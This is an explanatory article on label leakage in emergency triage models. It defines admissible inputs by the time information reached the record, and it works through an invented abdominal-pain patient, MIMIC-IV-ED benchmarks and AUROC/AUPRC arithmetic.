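# Label leakage in emergency triage models: the use of information recorded after triage

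## How triage works and what a triage model is asked to predict

Triage is the short first assessment on arrival at an emergency department. A nurse usually carries it out, and it determines how soon a doctor sees the patient. A triage model is a computer program that takes information the nurse has just collected, such as age, main complaint, pulse and blood pressure, and returns an urgency level or the probability that the patient will need a hospital bed or intensive care. Developers nearly always train and test these models on old hospital records, which also contain what happened after triage. If that later information gets into the model's inputs, the model will look more accurate in testing than it can be at the triage desk, where the information does not exist yet. This error is called label leakage.

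### The Emergency Severity Index

Triage nurses in the United States usually use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). The emergency physicians Richard Wuerz and David Eitel developed it in 1998, and 94% of American emergency departments now use it, according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023). The Manchester, Canadian and Australasian scales set a time within which a doctor should see patients at each level, but ESI does not.

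The nurse goes through four decision points in order. At point A, the nurse decides whether the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing or emergency drugs. If so, the patient is level 1 and the nurse stops there. At point B, the nurse decides whether the situation is high-risk, or the patient is newly confused or in severe pain or distress. If so, the patient is level 2. This level includes stable patients with a suspected heart attack, signs of a stroke, or a fever during chemotherapy. For everyone else, the nurse estimates at point C how many kinds of resource the patient will use before a doctor can decide where they go next. Two or more kinds make level 3, one makes level 4, and none makes level 5. At point D, the nurse checks the vital signs. In an adult, a heart rate above 100, a breathing rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation below 92% is a reason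 to consider moving the patient up to level 2.

At point C, a blood count and an electrolyte panel count as one resource because both are laboratory tests, while a blood count and a chest X-ray count as two. Intravenous fluids, injected medicines and a specialist's opinion also count as resources, but tablets, a tetanus shot, crutches and the physical examination do not.

Levels 3 to 5 are therefore a forecast. The nurse picks one before a doctor has ordered anything, guessing from experience what a department would normally do for a patient like this. This matters when training a model on ESI levels, because the tests a doctor orders an hour later are what the nurse was trying to predict.

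The triage level also describes the patient's condition at a particular time. A nurse may raise it if the patient gets worse in the waiting room, with a note explaining why, but the Emergency Nurses Association rules out any change once a physician or advanced practice provider has seen the patient.

### One patient, from arrival to billing

In an invented example, a 47-year-old man walks in on a Tuesday afternoon with abdominal pain that began that morning. At triage his heart rate is 94, his breathing rate 18, his oxygen saturation 98%, his blood pressure 128/76 and his temperature 37.6°C. He rates the pain at 6 out of 10, below the score of 7 at which nurses should start to consider level 2. He needs no lifesaving treatment, and the nurse finds no sign of a high-risk condition. The nurse expects him to need blood tests, intravenous fluids and probably a CT scan, which is at least two kinds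 of resource. Because his vital signs are also within the limits, the nurse assigns him level 3.

| Time | What happens | What enters the record |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 14:02 | He arrives and a clerk registers him | Arrival time, age, sex, means of arrival |
| 14:10 to 14:16 | The nurse triages him | Complaint, first vital signs, pain score, ESI level 3 |
| 15:05 | A physician sees him for the first time | Orders for blood tests and a CT scan, first lines of the physician's note |
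| 15:20 | A nurse draws blood | Time of the sample |
| 16:08 | The laboratory reports the result | White cell count of 17,800 per microlitre, well above normal |
| 16:30 | A nurse repeats the vital signs | Heart rate 118, blood pressure 98/58, temperature 38.7°C |
| 17:40 | The CT scan has shown a perforated appendix, and the physician decides to admit him (the disposition) | Decision to admit to a surgical ward |
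| 19:10 | He leaves the emergency department for the ward | Departure time |
| Saturday 11:30 | A surgeon signs the discharge summary | Diagnosis, operation, course of the stay |
| Thursday of the next week, 09:45 | A coder assigns the billing codes | Standard codes for diagnoses and procedures |

For this man, a triage model's prediction time is 14:16, when triage is complete and the model would have to give its answer. At that point he was a fairly ordinary level 3 patient, and nothing in the record pointed to a perforated appendix. Cases like his are fairly common. The nurses' association cites research in which up to 31% of patients with abdominal pain received too low an urgency rating, and it lists appendicitis among the diagnoses that staff most often miss.

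Researchers who want real records of this kind mostly use MIMIC-IV, a free database of de-identified records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that covers 364,627 patients from 2008 to 2022, with laboratory results, orders, prescriptions, billing codes and detailed intensive-care charts. A separately published emergency module, *MIMIC-IV-ED* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023), adds about 425,000 emergency visits from 2011 to 2019. Its six tables hold the visits themselves, the triage assessment, later vital signs, the medicines patients took at home, the medicines dispensed in the department, and the diagnoses that coders assigned afterwards. The database shifts each patient's dates but keeps the intervals between them. However, MIMIC's *The triage table* states that the triage assessment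 has no time of its own. According to the PhysioNet page for a newer collection, *Multimodal Clinical Monitoring in the Emergency Department (MC-MED)*, MIMIC-IV-ED was the only public emergency data set before that collection.

### Acuity labels and outcome labels

A triage model learns from past visits, each paired with a known answer called the label. For the man with abdominal pain, one possible label is the 3 that the nurse gave him. This is an acuity label, and a model trained on it learns to imitate nurses' triage decisions. An outcome label instead records whether a later event happened, such as admission, intensive care or death. His label would be yes for admission and no for intensive care.

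Acuity labels are convenient targets because nearly every visit has one, the nurse records it at triage, and the model's output is in units that staff already use. In MIMIC's triage table, the level is missing for 6,987 of 425,087 visits. KATE, a model that Ivanov and colleagues presented in 2021, predicts the ESI level from structured fields and text, according to the benchmark paper *ELICITED* (2026). Studies of large language models often use the same target. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) compared two language-model tools with the recorded ESI levels of 10,030 MIMIC-IV visits. The better tool matched the recorded level in 57.5% of visits and undertriaged 13.1%, meaning it chose a less urgent level than the recorded one.

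The recorded level may be wrong. The ESI handbook cites studies that put nurses' accuracy with the scale at 59%, and at about 43% for decision point B. The 43% comes from Ivanov and colleagues, who were presenting a competing model, so it deserves some caution. But Sax and colleagues also judged one patient in three to be mistriaged, in a study of 5.3 million visits to 21 hospitals summarised in ACEP Now (2023), a magazine for emergency physicians. Of the patients who needed life-stabilising treatment, nurses had put only 66% in level 1 or 2. The errors were more common for Black patients and people from poorer neighbourhoods. A model that reproduced the nurses' levels perfectly would reproduce these errors too.

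Another reason to predict outcomes is that ESI puts 50 to 70% of all patients in level 3, by ACEP Now's figures, and does little to separate the sick from the well among them. *Benchmarking Emergency Department Triage Prediction Models with Machine Learning* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a public benchmark built from 441,437 adult visits in the MIMIC emergency module, with three outcome labels: admission to hospital, a "critical outcome" (death in hospital, or transfer to intensive care within 12 hours) and a return to the emergency department within 72 hours. Urgency and outcome were only loosely related in these visits. Of the patients in level 1, 21% went home and 35% had a critical outcome. Only 1.3% of level 3 patients had one, but because the level is so large, they accounted for 12% of all critical outcomes. An outcome model might find those patients. Researchers at the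 health system Kaiser Permanente in northern California also aim to predict critical illness and admission, so that risk estimates can help staff sort patients as they arrive, according to *Machine Learning to Improve Patient Triage in the Emergency Department*, a page from AHRQ, the US agency for health-care research.

Outcomes are also imperfect measures of urgency. A patient with a severe allergic reaction or very low blood sugar belongs in level 1 but may recover within the hour and go home. According to the nurses' handbook, the likelihood of discharge has no bearing on the level. A model trained to predict admission would learn to rate such a patient as less urgent because prompt treatment worked. Admission is also a physician's decision, and its definition can vary. Xie and colleagues counted every visit with a linked hospital stay as an admission, which gave 47% of visits, while MIMIC's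 *The edstays table* lists "admitted" as the way of leaving for 158,010 of 425,087 visits, or 37%. The figures come from different releases of the data, but the difference in definition probably accounts for most of the gap. When other researchers used machine learning to predict admission, intensive care or death in about 50,000 children, a commentator in NEJM Clinician granted that the method suited the prediction of outcomes but asked whether that was "the right question".

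The best prediction target depends on how the model will be used. A critical outcome seems the better target for a tool that warns about dangerously ill patients in the waiting room. For a tool that decides who is seen first, an outcome label misses patients who avoided a critical outcome because they were treated quickly.

### From a visit to a row in a table

Most of these models cannot take in a visit as a series of events. They need a table with one row per visit and a fixed set of columns, so developers have to flatten the record. Xie and colleagues started from the list of visits and attached the other tables to it by means of shared identification numbers for the patient, the emergency visit and the hospital stay. Where a visit had many entries of one kind, they kept a single value, such as the last set of vital signs or the number of medicines. With some of their columns, the invented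 patient becomes this:

| Age | Triage heart rate | ESI level | Last heart rate in the department | Medicines dispensed | Hours in the department | Admitted | Critical outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 94 | 3 | 118 | 3 | 5.1 | 1 | 0 |

Every number in the row is correct, but the row doesn't show when each was recorded. A nurse measured the 94 before the prediction time and the 118 more than two hours after it. The three medicines that nurses gave him between 15:30 and 18:00 appear only as a count, and nobody could have known the 5.1 hours until he left. Because the join matches identification numbers and ignores times, only the column names still hint at the order of events. A learning algorithm doesn't use column names, and it will use any column that helps to predict the label.

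In their benchmark, Xie and colleagues report an average emergency department stay of 9.75 hours for admitted patients and 0.30 hours, or 18 minutes, for those who went home. An 18-minute average is hardly believable. The likely explanation is a bug that Johnson and colleagues describe in their release notes for the emergency module. In the first version, it gave every visit without an admission an apparent length of minutes or less, and they corrected it in May 2022. In a table with that bug, length of stay nearly reveals whether the patient was admitted. Xie and colleagues did not use the column to predict admission at triage, but it was in the master table, where others could use it by mistake even though length of stay is known only after the visit ends.

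Some recent benchmarks preserve the order in which information arrives at triage. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) compares two settings. In the first, a language model gets the whole structured record at once. In the second, it gets a conversation between nurse and patient piece by piece and must assign an ESI level after each piece. In *ELICITED*, the model must first question a simulated patient to get the information.

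### Measuring performance when the outcome is rare

Studies of triage models often use four measures, which can give very different impressions of the same model. For example, 20 of 1,000 visits might end in a critical outcome. This 2% rate is realistic, as Raita, Goto and colleagues (2019) found a rate of 2.1% in 135,470 visits in *Emergency department triage prediction of clinical outcomes using machine learning models*.

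The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. The 20 critical patients and the 980 others form 19,600 such pairs, and a model with an AUROC of 0.88 ranks the critical patient higher in 17,248 of them. Ranking patients at random would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average. The AUROC does not depend on how common the outcome is.

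To act on a model, staff need a threshold above which it raises an alert. Suppose the alert catches 80% of the critical patients and correctly leaves out 80% of the others, which is almost exactly what the best-known method in Xie and colleagues' benchmark, gradient boosting, achieved for critical outcomes. It then flags 16 of the 20 critical patients, along with 196 of the 980 others. The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are right:

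16 / (16 + 196) = 7.5%

So about 12 of every 13 alerts are false. By the same calculation, about 20% of alerts would be true at the benchmark's rate of 5.8%, and nearly 80% would be true for an outcome as common as admission is in the benchmark. The model's ability to tell the groups apart is the same in all three cases.

The AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) summarises the positive predictive value across all thresholds. A model that ranks patients at random has an AUPRC roughly equal to the event rate, here 0.02, so a value that looks poor may be good. In the benchmark, gradient boosting reached an AUROC of 0.881 and an AUPRC of 0.388 for critical outcomes. For admission, the AUROC was lower, at 0.820, but the AUPRC was 0.794, mostly because almost half the patients were admitted. Comparing AUPRCs between studies with different event rates makes little sense.

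Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the observed rates of the outcome. Among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about one in ten should have the outcome. If the predictions for the 1,000 visits average 6%, they imply 60 critical outcomes, but there were 20. Dividing every prediction by three would correct the average but leave the AUROC and the AUPRC unchanged, because the patients' order would not change. A model can rank patients very well and still mislead a nurse who reads its output as a probability.

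## Leakage is defined relative to the moment of prediction

The AUROC, the AUPRC and calibration measure a model's performance fairly only if the inputs used in testing will also be available when the model is in use. An input x is admissible for a prediction made at time t exactly when a(x) ≤ t, where the availability time a(x) is the moment when staff could first see the information in the record. For a triage model, t is the completion of triage, and everything that reaches the record later is post-triage information.

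Label leakage also requires that the inadmissible input carry information about the label. If a department assigned cubicles at random, the cubicle number would be inadmissible at triage, but it would not inflate the test results because it would be unrelated to how ill the patient is. In practice, departments put their sickest patients in the resuscitation room, so even a room number can leak information about the label.

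The rule depends on when information reached the record, regardless of event time, which is when something happened to the patient. The 47-year-old man with abdominal pain probably had an inflamed appendix already when the nurse finished triage at 14:16, but the evidence reached the record hours later and the billing code nine days later. The same kind of gap occurs within a single blood test. A nurse drew his blood at 15:20 and the laboratory reported the white cell count at 16:08, so a model that made its prediction at 15:30 could not have used the count, although the sample was already in the laboratory. A developer who filters results by the time of the sample would wrongly include the count.

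The prediction time also has to be one that staff could recognise without knowing the outcome. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, describe a common mistake in predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Developers use data from admission to onset for patients with sepsis, but data from the whole stay for everyone else. Only the patients without sepsis then have records of events close to discharge, such as coming off a ventilator, and a model can distinguish the groups using those records alone. The same kind of mistake in emergency care would be to test a model "two hours before transfer to intensive care". Nobody at the triage desk knows when that is, and most patients are never transferred. According to *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database*, a review of studies on critically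 ill children, whether researchers declare, defend and enforce their prediction time is a consistent marker of study quality.

### Where the definition comes from

The idea comes from data mining, where leakage had caused controversy in public contests such as the INFORMS 2010 Data Mining Challenge. Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, in *Leakage in data mining* (2012), defined it as the introduction of information about the target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". What is legitimate depends on the model's purpose, which can't be determined from the data alone, so Kaufman and colleagues begin with explicit modelling goals. When the goal is to predict a future event, legitimacy is mostly a matter of time. Clinical researchers know the resulting advice as the "no time machine" rule, under which a model should use nothing from after the moment of prediction.

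Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define leakage more broadly, as any spurious relationship between inputs and target that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. They gathered 22 papers from 17 scientific fields, which together found such errors in 294 other papers. Their taxonomy has eight types. Four are failures to keep training and test data apart: having no test set, pre-processing both sets together, selecting features on both together, and leaving duplicates across them. In another three, the test set does not match the population the researchers make claims about, because it is older than the training data, shares patients with it, or comes from biased sampling.

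The remaining type of leakage is the use of illegitimate features, which includes the use of information recorded after triage. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of a study that used blood-pressure drugs as an input for predicting high blood pressure. They do not subdivide this type because, they argue, judging a feature takes knowledge of the subject. They ask researchers to specify which features are suitable and why.

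The word "temporal" causes some confusion in this literature because it has two meanings. Kapoor and Narayanan use "temporal leakage" for cases where the test set contains data from before the training set. Ramadan and Liu (2025), who studied models that use billing codes, use "temporal label leakage" for cases where a model uses inputs before they are actually available. Suppose a developer trains a triage model on visits from 2015 to 2018, tests it on visits from 2019, and includes the last heart rate recorded in the department as an input. The model has no temporal leakage in Kapoor and Narayanan's sense, because the test visits come after the training visits. It does have temporal label leakage in Ramadan and Liu's sense, because every row includes a heart rate that was not yet available at triage.

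*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) also treats leakage as the use of information that is unavailable at prediction time. Data that exist because a clinician decided to act, such as a test order, may already be in the record by then, and the paper treats them as a separate problem.

### Cadence, perspective and applicability

Davis and colleagues argue in *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) that the "no time machine" rule is too simple. They define label leakage as the contamination of inputs with outcome information, and they consider some of it appropriate. The disagreement is partly one of vocabulary, since outcome information that is available in time does not count as leakage under the definition used here. They propose that developers consider the cadence, perspective and applicability of a model's predictions,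 all of which matter in an emergency department.

Cadence is the schedule on which the model runs. A model might run once, at the end of triage, or every hour until the patient leaves. For the man with abdominal pain, an hourly model would run at 14:16, 15:16, 16:16 and 17:16. His white cell count, reported at 16:08, is admissible only for the last two runs. If a developer builds one row per visit from the finished record and uses it to test all four runs, the earlier runs get data that was not yet available, including the white cell count.

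Perspective can mean the standpoint of the person who uses the prediction, including what that person already knows. At 17:40 the physician decided to admit the man. A model run at 18:00 could use that decision because it came before the prediction, and its forecast of admission would be almost perfect but useless to the physician. A bed manager on another floor might still want it. Someone reviewing last month's visits to count missed cases of appendicitis could even use the discharge codes, because the coders would have finished by then.

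Intensive care has a well-known example of the same problem. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) warns of a model that learns to predict death when staff have turned off the ventilator in the preceding hour. Families often decide to withdraw care at the end of a terminal illness, so everyone at the bedside already knows the patient will die. Although the ventilator setting was available at the moment of prediction, such a model detects the outcome rather than predicting it, as *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* puts it.

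Applicability is about which patients the predictions are for. Some patients arrive by transfer from another hospital, already on a ventilator and with an intensive-care bed reserved. "Arrived on a ventilator" is available at triage and reveals the intensive-care label, but nobody needs a prediction for these patients. Keeping them in the test set raises the AUROC because they are easy cases. The better remedy is to remove these patients and keep the input, which may still be informative for a patient put on a ventilator by an ambulance crew ten minutes earlier.

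Availability is therefore necessary for an honest triage model, but it doesn't guarantee a useful one.

### Other faults that inflate or distort results

A test score can be too high for reasons unrelated to the prediction time. Lasko and colleagues treat several of them separately. An overfit model relies on patterns that exist only by chance in its training data. In train-test contamination, information passes between the training and test sets, typically because the same patient is in both. In a change of population, the model is used with patients or working practices unlike those in its training data.

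CheXNet, a model that reads chest X-rays, had two of these faults. Its developers originally split the data by image, so X-rays of one patient could appear in both the training and test sets. They corrected this, but the model still did worse at other hospitals.

Label leakage can occur even when the training and test data are split correctly. In *bioLeak*, a paper on a software package for detecting leakage, Korkmaz (2026) simulated 40 people with three measurements each and inputs that were mostly noise. With all of a person's measurements on the same side of the split, the AUROC was 0.54, close to chance. Without changing the split, Korkmaz then added a column giving the share of each person's three measurements that were labeled "case", and the AUROC rose to 0.92. The column was computed from the labels, so no other way of dividing people between the training and test sets would have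 removed the leakage.

These faults come to light in different kinds of test:

| Fault | Example in a triage model | New patients, same hospital, old records | Old records from another hospital | Live use at the triage desk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label leakage | Last heart rate in the department as an input | Score stays high | Score usually stays high | Score falls, because the input does not exist yet |
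| Train-test contamination | One patient's visits in both sets | Score falls | Score falls | Score falls |
| Overfitting | A chance link between a rare complaint and admission | Score falls | Score falls | Score falls |
| Change of population | Training in a city hospital, use in a rural one | Score stays about the same | Score may fall | Score may fall where the patients differ |

A test at a second hospital is weak evidence that a model is free of label leakage, although researchers usually regard such a test as strong evidence that a model works. The second hospital's old records also contain the last heart rate of each visit, which may have been recorded after triage.

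### Hard cases

Suppose the nurse had taken the man's temperature again at 14:26, ten minutes after triage, and found 38.1°C instead of 37.6°C. The new reading is inadmissible for a model that predicts at 14:16. His fever was surely already developing, but a live model would have had only the 37.6°C reading. Nurses also don't recheck everyone, so the existence of a second reading may itself indicate that somebody was worried. The department could run the model again at 14:26 and use the new reading for that prediction. The reading would be admissible for the original prediction only if triage had still been under way at 14:26, because the model predicts at the end of triage, not a fixed number of minutes after arrival.

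Laboratory results and billing codes from last year's visit are admissible if the department can see them at triage. This visit's billing codes are inadmissible because they are recorded after triage. Results from earlier visits are also inadmissible if they arrive after triage. For example, a model cannot use the final result of a blood culture taken at a visit last week if the laboratory posted it an hour after today's triage.

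Whether a model can use ambulance vital signs depends on how and when the hospital records them. A crew might measure a patient's blood pressure at 13:45, well before arrival. If the triage nurse types the value into the triage form, the model can use it. If a clerk scans the crew's report at 15:40, after triage, the database may still show the value with its original time of 13:45, and a filter on event time would wrongly admit it. If the crew reports the value aloud at handover, the model can't use it until somebody enters it.

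Whether a model can use the nurse's Emergency Severity Index (ESI) level depends on the label and on the model's purpose. A model that runs once triage is complete and predicts intensive care admission can use the level, because the nurse has already recorded it. A model that helps the nurse choose the level cannot, because it has to run before the nurse has chosen. If the label is acuity, the level is what the model is meant to predict. A nurse may also correct the level later because the patient got worse in the waiting room. That correction is post-triage information for any model that runs at triage, so the developer needs the level as it stood at the moment of prediction.

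Whether a lactate result counts as label leakage depends on when the model makes its prediction. Suppose the laboratory had also measured the man's lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen, and reported a raised value at 16:08 with the white cell count. Using that value would be leakage in a model that predicts at 14:16, but it would be an ordinary input in one that predicts at 17:02, three hours after he arrived. The physician did not decide to admit him until 17:40, so his admission was still undecided at 17:02.

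| Input | Event time | Availability time | Model at triage, 14:16 | Model at three hours, 17:02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood test from last year's visit | Last year | Last year | Admissible | Admissible |
| Ambulance blood pressure, typed in by the triage nurse | 13:45 | 14:12 | Admissible | Admissible |
| Ambulance blood pressure, scanned in later | 13:45 | 15:40 | Inadmissible | Admissible |
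| ESI level, for an outcome label | 14:16 | 14:16 | Admissible | Admissible |
| Repeat temperature | 14:26 | 14:26 | Inadmissible | Admissible |
| Lactate | 15:20 | 16:08 | Inadmissible | Admissible |
| Decision to admit | 17:40 | 17:40 | Inadmissible | Inadmissible |

### Models that answer after three hours

Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, explicitly set a later prediction time, three hours after arrival. They used MC-MED, the newer emergency data set, of 118,385 adult visits to one academic medical centre between 2020 and 2022. They kept only the 78,475 visits in which staff had not decided within those three hours where the patient would go next. In the other visits, a model would have "predicted" a decision that had already been made. Statisticians call this a landmark design, which fixes one prediction time, keeps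 the patients who have not yet had the outcome, and counts only later events.

The restriction removed 39,910 visits, about a third, by the patients the department had dealt with fastest. These probably included many people with minor complaints and some so ill that they went almost directly to intensive care. Among the remaining visits, 2.3% ended in intensive care or death and 44.8% in admission. An AUROC from this group is weak evidence of how well a model would perform at the triage desk, where it would have to assess all patients.

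The inputs were the triage data, including the ESI level, plus summaries of the monitored vital signs and the 25 most commonly reported laboratory measurements up to the three-hour mark. Siddappa and colleagues then repeated the work on 100,000 stays from MIMIC's emergency module. There they applied the availability rule, counting a laboratory result only if staff had taken the sample after arrival and the system had stored the result by three hours. They were less strict about which patients to include at this second hospital, keeping everyone still in the department at three hours. Patients may wait a long time for a bed after a physician admits them, as the man with abdominal pain did for 90 minutes, so some of the second hospital's admissions were probably decided before the model made its prediction.

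Adding laboratory results, though legitimate, made a model worse at identifying admitted patients who had no results yet. Siddappa and colleagues compared a model with laboratory inputs to one retrained on the old inputs. Each model flagged the 20% of visits with the highest predicted risk of admission. The model with laboratory inputs flagged more admitted patients overall. But among admitted patients without laboratory results, it flagged only 4.2%, against 18.8% for the retrained model. At the second hospital, the figures were 4.9% and 22.6%. Patients with results had moved up the risk ranking and displaced those without. Using separate alert thresholds for the two groups reversed most or all of this loss with almost no downside.

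The study also contains a small example of train-test contamination without label leakage. Siddappa and colleagues filled in and scaled the added laboratory inputs using data from all visits, including test visits, but not the labels. They ran an additional check with the training visits alone.

### When "triage" means the first hour

Other researchers use a later prediction time but still call it triage. Solaiman, Sebastian and Tobden (2026), in *Benchmarking Early Deterioration Prediction Across Hospital-Rich and MCI-Like Emergency Triage*, built a benchmark from MIMIC's emergency module that uses information from the first hour after arrival. They describe it as leakage-aware and as reflecting what is available during initial triage. Its inputs include five blood measurements, among them creatinine and haemoglobin.

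The man with abdominal pain finished triage after 14 minutes, which leaves 46 minutes of the first hour for post-triage information. Nothing happened in that time because the physician did not see him until 15:05, but a patient in shock would have had blood tests, oxygen and a bedside team well within the hour. Using the full hour therefore adds information mainly about the sickest patients, whom the model is supposed to find. This design leaks in a triage model, but it is defensible in a model that predicts one hour after arrival if every result was in the record by then.

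Solaiman and colleagues predicted death in hospital for 10,000 patients. Their best model reached an AUROC of 0.809 with all inputs and 0.750 with the inputs they call "vital signs only". These patients were unusually sick. 12.1% died in hospital and 45.1% went to intensive care within 24 hours, whereas 5.8% of visits in Xie and colleagues' benchmark had a critical outcome.

The 0.750 is also doubtful as a measure of how much vital signs contribute to prediction. When Solaiman and colleagues removed each of five vital signs in turn, the AUROC of the same type of model fell to between 0.586 and 0.599 every time. It is unlikely that all five signs are that important. The reduced sets probably also lacked the patient's level of consciousness and use of oxygen, which the "vital signs" set includes, and these probably account for much of the 0.750. The benchmark takes both from MIMIC's charts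 for patients in intensive care, so the presence of any value may reveal where the patient went.

In an earlier version of the benchmark, *LLM-Assisted Emergency Triage Benchmark*, Sebastian, Tobden and Solaiman (2025) compared groups of inputs from the same first-hour window for predicting intensive care within 24 hours or death in hospital. The best models reached AUROCs of 0.80 on vital signs alone, 0.74 on bedside observations such as pain and acuity, and 0.71 on laboratory tests alone. They concluded that laboratory results matter less than vital signs in the earliest window.

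That may well be true, but these numbers are poor evidence for it. The data were a demonstration subset with 64 patients and 222 visits. Holding out 30% for testing leaves about 67 visits, about 18 of which had the outcome, so the margin of error on an AUROC of 0.80 is roughly ±0.13. The best AUROC was also lower with all inputs (0.73) than without laboratory tests (0.79), and two of the four models scored about 0.40 with all inputs, which is worse than guessing. Sebastian and colleagues suspect noise in the early laboratory data of the small subset.

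One input in the 2026 benchmark may record events that happen after the prediction. Solaiman and colleagues list "30-day readmission flags" among the features in their full set. If the flag marks patients who had left a hospital within the 30 days before this visit, it is admissible and probably useful. If it marks patients who returned within 30 days after this stay, it is inadmissible, and it is a very strong leak when the label is death in hospital, because patients who die there cannot be readmitted.

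Solaiman and colleagues write that they used no information from later encounters, which favours the harmless reading. Two other details count against it. They kept only each patient's first emergency visit, so a backward-looking flag could be positive only after a hospital stay that had not begun in the emergency department, and it would almost never be positive. They also call the utilisation variables "downstream" when explaining why the vital-signs set excludes them. The same group of features includes a flag for same-day emergency care, in which staff normally treat patients and send them home without a hospital stay, a decision made after triage. If either flag describes what happened later, part of the rise from 0.750 to 0.809 comes from marking patients already known to have survived.

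## How later vital signs and laboratory tests reveal the answer

Data recorded after triage can reveal the label for two reasons. If the label is the nurse's ESI level, that level partly determines the later data, because staff see, monitor and test patients sooner when they are rated urgent. If the label is an outcome such as intensive care, the later data are early signs of the outcome or records of it.

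### Consequences of the nurse's level

Dutch hospital records show how closely later care follows the triage level. In *The association between urgency level and hospital admission, mortality and resource utilization*, van Wegen, Fransen and colleagues (2025) counted what staff did for patients at each level of three triage scales. One of their six hospitals used ESI, and its two emergency departments had 214,267 visits. Their counts give these shares:

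| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Levels 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood test | 88% | 84% | 68% | 12% |
| X-ray, ultrasound or CT | 85% | 80% | 60% | 32% |
| Fluids | 50% | 42% | 14% | 2% |
| Medication | 50% | 70% | 43% | 24% |
| Median hours in the department | 1.9 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

These differences have several causes. Sicker patients need more tests whatever level the nurse picks. Levels 3 to 5 are forecasts of resource use, so a blood test partly confirms the forecast. The level also affects care because it determines the order in which patients are seen. The counts can't separate these causes, but the nurse had to choose the level before any of this care took place.

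The timing of care also varies with the triage level. Selva-Medrano, Laredo-Aguilera and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Nurse-Led Triage in the Emergency Department*, studied 493,211 visits to a hospital in Albacete, which uses a different five-level scale. Physicians made their first entry in the record an average of 38 minutes after triage for the most urgent level and 81 minutes for the least urgent. The 38 minutes probably overstates the wait for care, because staff treat a dying patient before writing notes. Selva-Medrano and colleagues also suspect a lag between care and documentation.

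Later data can even raise a model's score by helping it reproduce the nurse's mistakes. Suppose the nurse had wrongly assigned the 47-year-old man with abdominal pain to level 4. He would have waited longer, and his record would have shown no tests for the first few hours. A model with access to that record would predict level 4, and its prediction would count as correct.

Moving the prediction time later does not solve this problem, because the nurse needs help choosing the level at triage, and an hour later the decision is already made. A model that estimates the level from the whole visit would be useful only for reviewing past triage decisions.

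### Signs, records and causes of an outcome

When the label is an outcome, a model that predicts later can often legitimately use the same data. The man's heart rate of 118 at 16:30 and his white cell count at 16:08 were signs of a perforated appendix, and a model run at 16:45 could have used both to predict his admission. Vital signs that a nurse measured at 18:30, while he waited for a bed, would leak the outcome, since they would exist only because the physician had already admitted him.

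Some signs appear after the diagnosis has become obvious but before the formal label. Lasko and colleagues give the example of fever and a fast heart rate in a patient whom clinicians already recognise as septic, before anyone has recorded the diagnosis. A model that predicts sepsis at that point is less useful than its score suggests.

A test result can also help to cause the outcome when the outcome is a clinician's decision. For example, Mansella, Klotzbücher and colleagues (2026) note in *Emergency Severity Index Stratified by Post-Triage Lactate* that physicians often regard a high lactate value as a sign of critical illness and may send the patient to intensive care because of it. A model that predicts intensive care from lactate may therefore be learning how physicians react to the result as well as how ill the patient is.

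### The value of a result and its existence

The most obvious way a later test reveals the answer is through its value. Mansella and colleagues studied 3,909 patients whom physicians at a Swiss hospital had admitted and tested for lactate. Of those with a value below 2 mmol/L, 2.3% died in hospital, compared with 25.1% of those with a value of 4 mmol/L or more. The value contains information about the illness, but it is not yet available at triage.

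The existence of a test result can also reveal the answer, even if a developer deletes every value. Suppose 100 of 1,000 visits are critical. Physicians order a lactate test at some point for 80 of those 100 patients and for 180 of the other 900. The developer keeps only a yes-or-no column, "lactate ordered".

The column identifies 80% of the critical patients and correctly leaves out 720 of the 900 others, which is also 80%. For a yes/no input, the AUROC is the average of these two shares:

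(0.8 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.80

Counting pairs gives the same result. There are 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of a critical patient and another patient. In 80 × 720 = 57,600 of them, only the critical patient has an order. In another 28,800, both patients or neither have an order, and these ties count as half. The total is 72,000 out of 90,000, or 0.80. The positive predictive value is 80 / 260, or 31%, about three times the overall rate of 10%.

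At triage, nobody has an order yet. The column is "no" for all 1,000 patients, so the model cannot rank them and the AUROC is 0.5. The predictions are also badly calibrated. In the old records, 20 of the 740 patients without an order were critical, so the model learned that "no" means a risk of 2.7%. It now assigns that risk to everyone, which amounts to predicting 27 critical patients when there are 100.

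A model with other inputs would not fall all the way to 0.5, because the triage vital signs would still help. It would probably do worse than a model trained without the lactate column, though, because during training the column explained much of the risk that the model would otherwise have learned to predict from the pulse, the blood pressure and the complaint.

How much the presence of a test result reveals depends on how selectively physicians order the test. In the Dutch hospital, a single column for "had a blood test" would separate levels 1 to 3 from levels 4 and 5 with an AUROC of 0.80, by the same formula. In Mansella and colleagues' hospital, physicians measured lactate in 82% of admitted patients with a recorded ESI level. There, whether lactate was measured would predict death in hospital with an AUROC of only 0.56.

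The signal is stronger when patients who went home are included. *Disposition Decision Support by Laboratory Based Outcome Prediction*, which draws on the same group of Swiss emergency patients, reports 183 deaths among 8,687 patients with laboratory data and 14 among 5,736 without. If all 14 deaths happened in hospital, whether a patient had any laboratory data would predict in-hospital death with an AUROC of about 0.67. The patients without data were younger, had less urgent triage levels and had better outcomes.

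### Counts and whole-visit summaries

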